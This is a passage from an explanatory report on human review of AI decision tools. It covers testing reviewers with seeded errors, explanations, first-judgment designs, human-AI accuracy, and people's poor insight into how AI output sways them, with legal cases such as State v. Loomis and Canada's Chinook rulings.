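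Workers in that experiment caught typing errors far more often than broken definitions, so an employer that seeded only typing errors would overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. Seeding also can't easily reveal a tool that marks one group down slightly. Spatola reports from his own research that people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers later became worse at spotting even obvious errors. A test in the first week of training would miss that decline.

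Testing managers with seeded errors can also change how carefully they review. If the tool is normally wrong in 5% of cases and the employer adds an equal number of seeded errors, the manager sees about twice as many errors as usual and may become more alert. Employers may welcome the extra care, but they can't assume it will last once the tests stop.

The main drawback of this test is the staff time it takes. If 30 managers each review 20 seeded applications at five minutes apiece, that takes 50 hours, not counting the matching applications with right scores or the work of preparing them all. Real applicants also wait longer. An organisation that gives its reviewers a few seconds per case is unlikely to run this test voluntarily, and would learn little from it beyond what the review times already show.

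There are strict ethical limits on testing reviewers with false outputs in live cases. An employer must not give a real applicant a false score of 42 to see whether the manager notices, because the manager may miss it. The same goes for a false "low" rating for a woman who has just reported an assault, or a false mismatch on a patient's claim. Organisations should use invented people or closed cases, and have someone ready to intercept every seeded case before it has any effect. This is fairly easy when reviewers work from files, but much harder for the police, because an officer fills in the VioGén form after speaking to the woman. A drill would need actors or a training exercise, where officers know that nobody is in danger.

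Drills also affect staff. The employer can tell managers that drills happen but not when. If it punishes individuals for missing errors, it gives them a new reason to fear blame, and they may override correct scores to protect themselves.

A good test result doesn't apply to every candidate either. The manager in the ICO's case study might catch every false score among the greens and ambers but miss every one among the reds. Our applicant would need to know how the manager did with scores like 42, and even then the test would give only the odds that someone noticed a misread date. Finding out whether anyone opened this application would require checking the log.

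## What helps people judge AI output for themselves?

An employer that tests its managers by planting errors in an AI tool's scores may find that they miss most of the errors. It then has to improve *appropriate reliance*, which means following AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is harder than changing how often managers agree with the tool, because a remedy that makes them more suspicious also leads them to reject more correct scores, and one that makes them more trusting also leads them to accept more wrong ones.

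### Showing how the system reached its output

In theory, a manager who learns that a score of 42 reflects short stays in previous jobs can check this against the CV and reject the score if the tool misread a date. Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people using it. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often, even a meaningless explanation, could have raised their accuracy.

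The researchers chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. 1,626 online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the answer. On the beer reviews, workers alone got 82% right and the AI alone got 84%. Workers who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words got 88%.

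Explanations of the AI's answers made workers more accurate when the AI was right but, on the beer reviews and the law questions, less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. An argument for an answer can persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Some workers also said they used the highlights to skim the reviews, which would make it harder to notice anything the AI had overlooked.

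*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people decide whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. An explanation should therefore help only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. The researchers tested this with mazes in which a simulated AI named the exit and was right 80% of the time. For half of the 340 participants in the first experiment, the AI also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

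In small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, where finding the exit unaided was hard, it led people to accept fewer wrong answers. A route written out as "left, up, right" did not help in medium mazes, because following it took too much effort.

A simplified version of this account says that a manager checks a score when

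*q* × *B* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the score is wrong, *B* is what catching an error is worth to the manager, and *c* is the effort of checking. Suppose the tool is wrong about one applicant in 20 and the manager would spend up to 30 minutes to avoid a mistake. Checking is then worth 1.5 minutes. Reading the application takes five, so the manager accepts the score. If the explanation names the job and dates behind "short stays", comparing them with the CV takes 30 seconds and the manager checks. An explanation that gives only "−11 for short stays" saves little effort, because the manager still has to search the CV.

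An explanation that shows an AI's error helps only if people recognise the error. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. A standard AI with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while a deliberately biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not reverse that drop. The explanations showed the biased AI relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

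Language models can explain their output in prose, which might be easier to judge than a highlighted image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the single-diagnosis group.

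The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% when it came with little or none. The model was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75%), so the radiologists who saw this reasoning received better advice. Their advantage remained after one statistical adjustment for this, but it was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, although this left out the cases where AI support made the most difference.

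The list of five had a clearer effect, and it was harmful. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. Doctors use such lists to keep an open mind, but Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a long list looks complete, so readers stop looking for anything outside it. A hiring tool that lists five concerns about an applicant could have the same effect.

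Other recent results are mixed. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. When they also saw a map of the pixels behind the prediction, their accuracy was 88.5%, but this further increase could be due to chance. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, however, some people who had misread a radiology report corrected their answer after seeing the explanation of a wrong prediction, perhaps because the reasons it gave made them think again.

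Employers should choose explanations that point to evidence a manager can check quickly, though managers will catch misread dates this way more easily than they will catch a badly designed score.

### Asking for a first judgment

The manager writes down "interview" or "reject" before the 42 appears, which is meant to prevent the anchoring described earlier. Psychologists call a step like this a *cognitive forcing function*, which interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision.

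*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestions on 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

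| Share of workers picking the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | With a forcing function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right (implied by the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people's accuracy more than tripled if they were forced to think, but they still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because workers who resisted more wrong suggestions also seem to have passed up some right ones (bottom row). The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so making a first judgment had no clear advantage over a short wait. Only workers who enjoy demanding mental tasks clearly benefited on the strictest measure, which was getting both choices right when the AI was wrong.

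A trial published in November 2026 casts more doubt on the value of having people make a judgment before they see the AI's answer. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's.

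The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and those who answered before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall. In the last block they scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, but answering first was meant to raise accuracy, not lower it. The unaided answers from the group that answered first did not get significantly worse as the AI failed. From the second block onwards, they were more accurate than the answers people gave with the AI's help, so a physician who ignored the AI would typically have done better.

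A first judgment makes people think before they see the output, but it doesn't tell them whom to believe when the two disagree. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the physician should expect the AI to be right in 86% of their disagreements:

(0.96 × 0.2) / (0.96 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8) ≈ 0.86

Switching is then sensible. But if the AI is actually right only half the time, it is right in just 20% of the disagreements. So the participants' mistake may have been believing the advertised accuracy for too long. Their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

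Several features of the trial limit how far its results apply to other workplaces. The AI got worse far more quickly than most real systems would. It also always got worse in the same order, so tiredness may explain part of the decline. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign that something was wrong, which may have confused people. And the AI gave only a label, whereas the workers choosing ingredients also had an explanation to compare with their own answer. A first judgment may work better when the output includes reasons a person can dispute.

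*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing clinicians an AI's opinion before and after they gave their own, using an AI that was usually right. Seventy clinicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its analysis with the clinician's and criticise both. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources such as medical databases, 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second. The 3-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. But for final diagnoses and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

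The AI also gave a less independent second opinion when it had already seen the clinician's answers. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, despite instructions to disregard them, compared with 3% when it went first. A manager who types "I'd reject this one" and then asks a chatbot for its view may get their own opinion back. The employer can avoid this by generating the AI's output without the manager's judgment and showing it only after the manager has recorded a view.

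### Changing what checking costs and earns

The inequality *q* × *B* > *c* also helps in choosing other remedies. Extra steps, or friction, can slow people down, but their effect depends on which choice they make harder. The 30-second wait in the ingredient experiment delayed everyone, whatever they decided. An employer could ask for one specific fact from the application with every decision, instead of a reason only for overrides, so that agreeing and disagreeing take the same effort.

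Rewards can raise *B*. In another maze experiment with 114 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a right answer paid more. The small bonus offered to workers in the greenhouse gas experiment did not have this effect. Hiring managers are harder to reward, since the employer never learns whether a rejected applicant would have done well. The employer could reward them for results on seeded cases, or at least stop rewarding speed. A scorecard that counts cleared cases, like the one Cigna sent its doctors, discourages checking.

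Training people about bias seems less effective than changing the task. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis in which prompts during the decision improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about common errors in advance. This makes sense if people accept wrong output because checking it takes effort, rather than because they don't know about automation bias. Training should help more when people lack the knowledge to judge the case. A manager who doesn't know which licences a job requires won't notice that the tool's output leaves one out, however long they think about it.

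Mitchell and colleagues recommend training reviewers to recognise their own fatigue, rotating them before their attention fails, and having them keep practising the underlying task. These proposals draw on decades of research into automation, but the paper doesn't test them.

Most of these remedies also take time. In the earlier example based on the ICO's case study, the manager spent 330 minutes on 200 candidates, mostly on those the tool scored highly. Spending five minutes on every candidate before revealing the score would take 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. If the employer adds a first judgment to the form without reducing the caseload, the manager will probably enter "reject" for 100 candidates without reviewing them, then look at the scores. Lower caseloads don't guarantee careful review, since the pathologists made the same number of wrong reversals with and without a time limit,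 but the other remedies can't work if nobody has time to open the files.

### Do people and AI decide better together?

"Better" can mean better than the person alone or better than the more accurate of the person and the AI. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the more accurate of the two working alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating content showed more promise. Combinations tended to beat both partners when the person was more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

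The table shows two older results that Bansal and colleagues collected, their own result for beer reviews, and the scores from Everett and colleagues' trial.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Predicting people's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% |
| Diagnosing written cases, AI first | 75% | 87% | 85% |
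| Diagnosing written cases, AI second | 75% | 87% | 82% |

Only the people judging beer reviews did better with the AI than the AI did alone. On their own, they were about as accurate as the AI, and they found some of the reviews it got wrong easy to judge, so each could correct the other. In the diagnosis trial, the differences between the AI alone and the clinicians using it were small enough to be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the clinicians improved on the AI's accuracy.

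Later research has found similar results. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises reviews from 2026 in which clinicians with language models diagnosed better than clinicians alone on several measures, though the effects varied widely and many of the studies were at risk of bias. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the model alone did better than every group of radiologists, including those who saw its reasoning.

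People can do better with AI than alone but also share more of its errors. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 62% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if they could see it and 39% of the time if they couldn't. Since doctors often made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion, only the 17-point difference could be due to seeing it, and that difference was not statistically significant. The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

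### The price of independence

When a tool is more accurate than the manager using it, the manager can make the employer's decisions worse by thinking more independently. Suppose the tool makes the right recommendation for 90 of 100 applicants, and a manager who ignores it is right 80% of the time, whether or not the tool is right. The manager corrects 8 of the tool's 10 errors, which would be an excellent result in a seeded-error test, but also overturns 18 of its 90 right recommendations. The employer therefore gets 80 decisions right instead of 90.

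In terms of the earlier measures, where *p* is the share of outputs that are right and *f*ᵣ and *f*ᵥ are the shares of right and wrong outputs that the reviewer follows, review of yes-or-no recommendations improves on the tool only if

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*ᵥ) > *p* × (1 − *f*ᵣ)

Human review makes decisions more accurate only if the reviewer corrects more of the AI tool's errors than they spoil good recommendations. If the tool is right 90% of the time and the reviewer corrects half of its errors, that fixes five decisions per 100, so review still helps if the reviewer spoils no more than four. If the tool is right 98% of the time, correcting half of its errors fixes one decision per 100, and spoiling a single good recommendation cancels the gain.

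In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans for this dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. Without AI, they misdiagnosed about 21% of the severe cases. The AI had given every severe case a high probability, but when the cardiologists saw its results, their misdiagnosis rate improved only slightly, and the main measure of accuracy did not improve significantly. They kept making errors on one less obvious form of the disease even when the AI pointed to the right diagnosis.

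A deployer may still want independent judgment, partly because a tool's accuracy can change without anyone noticing. If the manager who is right 80% of the time alone uses a tool that is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the manager's first judgments will conflict with the tool's recommendations in 26% of cases. If the tool's accuracy drops to 50%, the conflicts rise to 50%. An employer that records first judgments can see that rise without knowing which answers are right, even if the manager notices nothing. The conflicts won't increase if managers simply copy the tool. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and providers are better placed than busy physicians to spot a failing system, because they can monitor results across many cases.

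A tool's accuracy figure also depends on the cases and the standard of correctness used to test it. Testers can compare a tool's reading of a heart scan with an expert's diagnosis, but they have no such answer for a job applicant. A hiring tool can predict past managers' choices very accurately by copying their mistakes. If it penalises career breaks, every applicant who has taken one loses points. Managers have prejudices too, but different managers are less likely to make identical mistakes, so an applicant rejected by one may succeed with another.

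Practicing without AI may also preserve the skills people need to review its output. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least ready to take over when it fails. Schlicker and colleagues think that requiring physicians to make their own judgment first might help them keep their diagnostic skills, though the trial didn't measure this.

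Employers can use different arrangements for different applications. They could ask managers to judge a random 100 of the 1,000 applications before seeing the scores, which would take a little over eight hours at five minutes each. The employer would learn how often managers and the tool disagree, including about applicants with low scores, and the managers would stay in practice. This would help our applicant only if their application was among the 100. If the employer has good evidence that the tool judges applicants better than its managers do, it may prefer to let the tool decide the rest, where the law allows this. It should then tell applicants so and provide the safeguards that automated decisions require, instead of paying managers to approve scores they don't really intend to question.

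## Can decision makers say how much the AI influenced them?

When an applicant asks what part the tool played in a rejection, the employer will usually ask the hiring manager. The manager might answer, "I saw the 42, but I'd have rejected the application anyway." The manager can remember seeing the score, but has to infer what they would have decided without it, because they never made that decision.

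The value of such a statement depends on how much more often the manager would make it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose the manager says "the score made no difference" in 95% of the cases where it made none, but also in 70% of the cases where it changed the outcome. Someone who thought the two equally likely before hearing the statement should then be only 58% confident that the score made no difference. The second figure can be high even if the manager is honest, because people can be wrong about why they chose something.

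### Explaining one's own choices

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it.

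Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran a test that is closer to our example. Students read the file of a woman applying for a job and rated her intelligence, how likeable she was, and other qualities. The researchers varied details in the file, such as her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during an interview. The students then said how much each detail had affected their ratings. They were accurate about what had affected their ratings of her intelligence, but not their other ratings. People who had never seen the file, and only guessed how such details would affect someone, gave much the same answers as the students. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgments with common-sense theories about what influences judgments, and that their explanations are accurate when the theory happens to be.

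A manager who explains a rejection may be doing the same. If so, the applicant learns little more from the manager's account of the score's influence than an outsider could have guessed.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues went further in 2005 by asking people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The researcher then handed over the chosen photograph, except in three of the 15 trials, when a card trick was used to hand over the other one. On some trials, the researcher asked participants to explain their choice. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, including those they said only afterwards that they had suspected. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down, and some cited details found only in the wrong photograph,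 such as earrings. These explanations were about as detailed and confident as the explanations of real choices. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

Critics have made several good replies. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that researchers detect effects like that of position by comparing many people, which no single shopper can do. Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that the shoppers may even have been right. If they looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last, their choice depended on the order of inspection rather than the position on the table. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to during a task, but that their reports become less reliable when researchers later ask them for causes.

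Choice blindness shows that people can produce a convincing reason that played no part in their choice, so a convincing reason is weak evidence of what influenced the choice. But it doesn't show that people's reasons for real choices are false, and the participants had little at stake. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment but had a trained interviewer help some participants recall, step by step, how they had made a choice. Those participants detected 80% of the swaps.

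So an employer will learn more by asking the manager about particular events soon after the decision. "Had you opened the CV when you saw the score?" is a better question than "How much did the score influence you?"

### What people say about the influence of AI

These older experiments involved no AI, but *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested AI summaries of product reviews on 278 adults in the United States. Participants imagined buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. For each product they read the seller's description, then an AI summary and four customer reviews, in either order. They rated the product on a five-point scale after every step, which showed how far each source moved them. The summaries were real ones from Amazon, in positive and negative versions that covered the same features.

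The summary's effect depended heavily on when people saw it. In the researchers' model, it moved people's attitude by about 0.9 points on average if it came before the reviews and 0.4 points if it came after. Negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. When the summary came first, a negative one lowered ratings by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by only about 0.3, perhaps because the seller's description had already given people a good opinion of the product.

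Participants also ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful each had been to their decision. Wang and colleagues compared these rankings with the measured changes:

| Comparison of the ranking with the measured effect | Intention to buy | Attitude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ranking matched the source that had moved the person more | 67.4% | 66.2% |
| The person ranked the reviews higher, but the summary had moved them more | 27.8% | 28.3% |
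| The person ranked the summary higher, but the reviews had moved them more | 4.8% | 5.5% |

Participants therefore understated the summary's influence more than five times as often as they overstated it. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." This fits Nisbett and Wilson's account, since someone who believes this about themselves will explain their decisions that way even when it is wrong.

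The match of about 67% is weak evidence that participants knew what had influenced them. They ranked the reviews above the summary in about 84% of cases, and someone who always did so, without any insight, would have matched the measured effect in 61% to 72% of cases, depending on how ties are counted. The rankings did contain some information, since people tended to rank a source higher when it had influenced them more, but the correlations were modest (0.22 to 0.25).

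The 28% probably overstates how often people were wrong about influence. The researchers asked which source was *helpful*, and a person can know that a summary swayed them and still consider it unhelpful. They also measured each source's effect as the change from the rating just before it, which favours whichever source comes first when the two agree. Suppose a positive summary raises someone's rating from 3 to 5, and equally positive reviews then leave it at 5. By this measure, the summary had a two-point effect and the reviews had none, although the reviews alone might have produced the same 5. A participant who ranks the reviews higher is not clearly mistaken. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and they call it exploratory.

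Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked people directly about the AI's influence on them. Their 240 participants, all with some experience of investing, ranked three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments. The evidence supported any order. Participants then discussed the companies with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it in advance, and ranked them again. For half the participants, the AI used the same facts about the companies but tied its arguments to personal details such as their job, age, income and values.

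| | Without personal details | With personal details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| How influenced they felt (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| How right they thought the AI's ranking was (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |

The participants who heard personalised arguments noticed the tailoring but were still more influenced. They also felt more influenced, so they were right that the influence was greater, which is more encouraging for role explanations than the summary experiment. Participants who called themselves less expert also felt more influenced, and on average they moved further towards the AI's ranking.

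However, these are group averages, so they don't show that the people who felt most influenced were the ones who changed their rankings. The participants also had unusual help in judging the AI's influence. They had written down a ranking before the conversation, saw it on the screen beside the AI's, and answered the questions about influence immediately after ranking the companies again. Someone who remembers putting Company B first and has just put Company A first can work out that the AI had an effect without any insight into their own thinking. A manager who sees the 42 before forming a view has no earlier answer to compare with their final one.

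People's opinions of the AI were a poor guide to its influence. Personalised arguments had no detectable effect on how correct, intelligent, likeable or trustworthy people found the AI. Participants who started furthest from the AI's ranking thought its advice less sound but moved further towards it, partly because they had further to go. A manager who says "I don't think much of that tool" may be sincere, but the remark is not evidence that the tool's score had no effect.

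### From shoppers to officials

The participants in both experiments were online volunteers who spent a few minutes making hypothetical choices. Officials and hiring managers may notice more of the AI's influence, because they have training, face real consequences, and often have to write down their reasons. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer found that people's sense of their own responsibility when working with an automated aid largely tracked their measured responsibility, so self-reports have some value.

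Other differences make an official's account less reliable. The volunteers answered within minutes, about products or companies they had just looked at, whereas a visa officer may have to explain a refusal months later, after deciding hundreds of other cases. The volunteers also had nothing to gain from a particular answer. An official who admits that a score decided the case may expose the decision to a legal challenge, and a manager who admits it may cause the decision to be classed as automated rather than human.

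Professional training doesn't guarantee awareness either. In the heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues, few participants mentioned unprompted that the AI was getting worse. Failing to notice the tool's errors isn't the same as misjudging its influence, but a person who misses the errors will find it hard to report how much the tool influenced their decision.

The 28% therefore shouldn't be taken as the error rate for judges or recruiters. The direction of the error is more likely to carry over than the rate, because officials share the flattering belief that they decide for themselves and have stronger reasons to keep it.

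### State v. Loomis

The sentencing of Eric Loomis shows a court relying on such a statement. His COMPAS report rated him high risk on all three scales, and the prosecutor asked the judge to use it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) quotes the judge's explanation at sentencing. He told Loomis that the assessment had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and the risk assessment tools, which together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend".

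When the same judge heard Loomis's request for a new sentencing hearing, he gave the assurance mentioned earlier that "the sentence would have been exactly the same" without the tool.

Both statements can be true, because a judge can cite three reasons when two would have been enough. But the judge gave his assurance while deciding whether his own sentence should stand. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that assurance, holding that he had "essentially" given the score "little or no weight", and repeated it when concluding that he had not violated Loomis's rights.

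The court had other evidence. In the transcript, the judge discussed the offence, Loomis's character and the need to protect the public. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he wouldn't have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. This is good evidence that the other factors could justify the sentence, but it doesn't establish that the judge would have given the same sentence without the score, since a range of sentences may be lawful and a score can affect which one a judge chooses.

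The court's instructions for future cases contain the same substitution. Judges must explain which factors, apart from the score, "independently support the sentence imposed". An appeal court can check this by reading the explanation. But a judge persuaded by the score can usually find independent support too, much as the participants in the photograph experiment found reasons for the wrong face.

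Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to draw the line more sharply in a separate opinion. She wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS, meaning observe it and weigh it with other factors, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. But as the earlier weighting example shows, if a judge gives the score any real weight, it will tip some close cases, and in those cases the sentence does depend on it. To follow her rule, the judge would have to know which cases those were. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to evaluate the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. Her proposal would reveal what a judge thought of COMPAS, but the investment experiment suggests that a judge's opinion of the tool is a poor guide to how much it influenced them.

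To check the judge's claim, the court would have needed a provisional sentence that he wrote down before seeing the score. Without one, researchers could have given the case file to other judges, leaving the COMPAS report out of half the copies. His claim would have been more believable if both groups passed similar sentences and less believable if the judges who saw the report were much harsher, though he might still have been an exception.

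### The Canadian rulings on Chinook

Canadian judges have faced a similar problem with Chinook, a tool that the immigration department (IRCC) uses to process visa and permit applications. IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a parliamentary briefing, describes it as an Excel-based tool that uses no AI and simplifies how officers see an applicant's information. But Chinook raises the same question as an AI summary or draft, because it arranges the information officers see into columns and offers ready-made reasons for refusal that they can adapt.

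In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that AI had made the decision. According to BC Injury Law's *Federal Court Greenlights Use of AI to Write Legal Decisions*, Justice Brown answered that the decision was "made by a Visa Officer and not by software". He held that the court had to assess whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of any use of AI. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools* points out that nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook works.

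The quoted words establish who formally made the decision. They would be true whether the officer studied the whole file or glanced at a row in a spreadsheet and picked a paragraph from a menu.

Later applicants had to show what the tool had done in their own case. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) explains that the applicant in *Raja*, also from 2023, failed because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to miss anything important. A 2025 ruling, *Pjetracaj*, may have made this even harder, since Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI* identifies a developing requirement of "clear evidence".

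The Federal Court of Canada addressed this question most fully in *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024). An officer using the Chinook tool had refused a study permit to Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian who had run a production business and wanted to study management in Canada. Her lawyers argued that the tool had constrained the officer's judgment and that the officer probably hadn't seen everything in the file. They also complained that the court couldn't check this because the department had not kept the Chinook material.

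Justice Battista called the first argument speculative. On the second, he applied a long-standing presumption that an official has considered all of the evidence unless the applicant proves otherwise. He also refused to treat the officer's working notes as necessary to the case, because they were evidence of her thoughts, which are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" when a court reviews an official's stated reasons.

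The wording of the officer's sworn statement resembled that of another officer's statement in a similar case. The judge saw nothing sinister in this, since a lawyer may have drafted both. He may well be right, but a lawyer's standard wording is poor evidence of what the officer was thinking about this particular file.

One of the officer's statements was easier to test. Under cross-examination, she said she didn't know what Chinook's "risk indicators" were. These are warnings based on patterns the department detected in earlier applications. The case file had "N/A" where any such warning would have appeared. The court could therefore conclude, without relying on her insight into her own mind, that risk indicators had played no part in the refusal.

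Mehrara won anyway, because the officer had doubted that the course was a logical next step without addressing the detailed plan in which Mehrara explained why it was. The strength of the Canadian approach is that a court can overturn a badly reasoned refusal without working out whether Chinook, haste or something else caused the fault. In *Khosravi*, another case that Karas and Asadi describe, the judge also set aside a refusal that ignored a study plan. He did not find that Chinook had caused this, but warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool shows the officer only part of the application.

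This helps only people whose refusals are poorly explained. If the ready-made paragraph happens to fit the file, the refusal will look reasonable even if the officer read nothing else. According to *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on the blog Administrative Law Matters, *Mehrara* entitles applicants to know "not much at all" about the technology.

The applicant also has to prove the tool's effect with evidence that the department destroys. Justice Battista noted the department's "systematic daily deletion" of material from processing tools and said that this "may not reflect best practice", particularly where risk indicators are present. To test whether Chinook had narrowed the officer's view of Mehrara's file, the court would have needed the spreadsheet as the officer saw it, her working notes, the refusal text before she edited it, and a log of the documents she opened. It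 could then have checked whether she had opened the study plan instead of presuming that she had.

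## How can the influence of AI output be measured?

People can't reliably report how much an AI system influenced them, so researchers compare decisions instead. The influence of a score of 42 is the difference between the manager's decision after seeing it and the decision the same manager would have made about the same application without it, or with a different score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) writes the decision made with the output as *D*(1) and the decision without it as *D*(0). The output influenced the decision if the two differ.

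Only one of them ever happens. For an applicant with a low score, there are four possibilities:

| Decision with the score | Decision without it | What the score did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reject | Reject | Nothing |
| Reject | Interview | Caused the rejection |
| Interview | Interview | Nothing |
| Interview | Reject | Caused the interview |

The last row is unusual but possible, for example if a manager distrusts the tool and takes a second look at the people it marks down. An employer that observes a rejection knows only that the applicant belongs in one of the top two rows. To tell which, it needs evidence of what the manager would have decided without the score, such as the manager's answer before seeing it or decisions about similar applicants whose scores the manager never saw.

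### Before and after

In a *judge-advisor system*, a person gives an answer, receives advice and then answers again. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) used this design in *More Isn't Always Better*. Their 348 online participants predicted such things as whether a stranger earned more than $50,000 a year. They made a prediction, read the predictions and reasons of one, three or five AIs, and predicted again. Advice from three AIs made people more accurate than advice from one, but five AIs brought no further gain.

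When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

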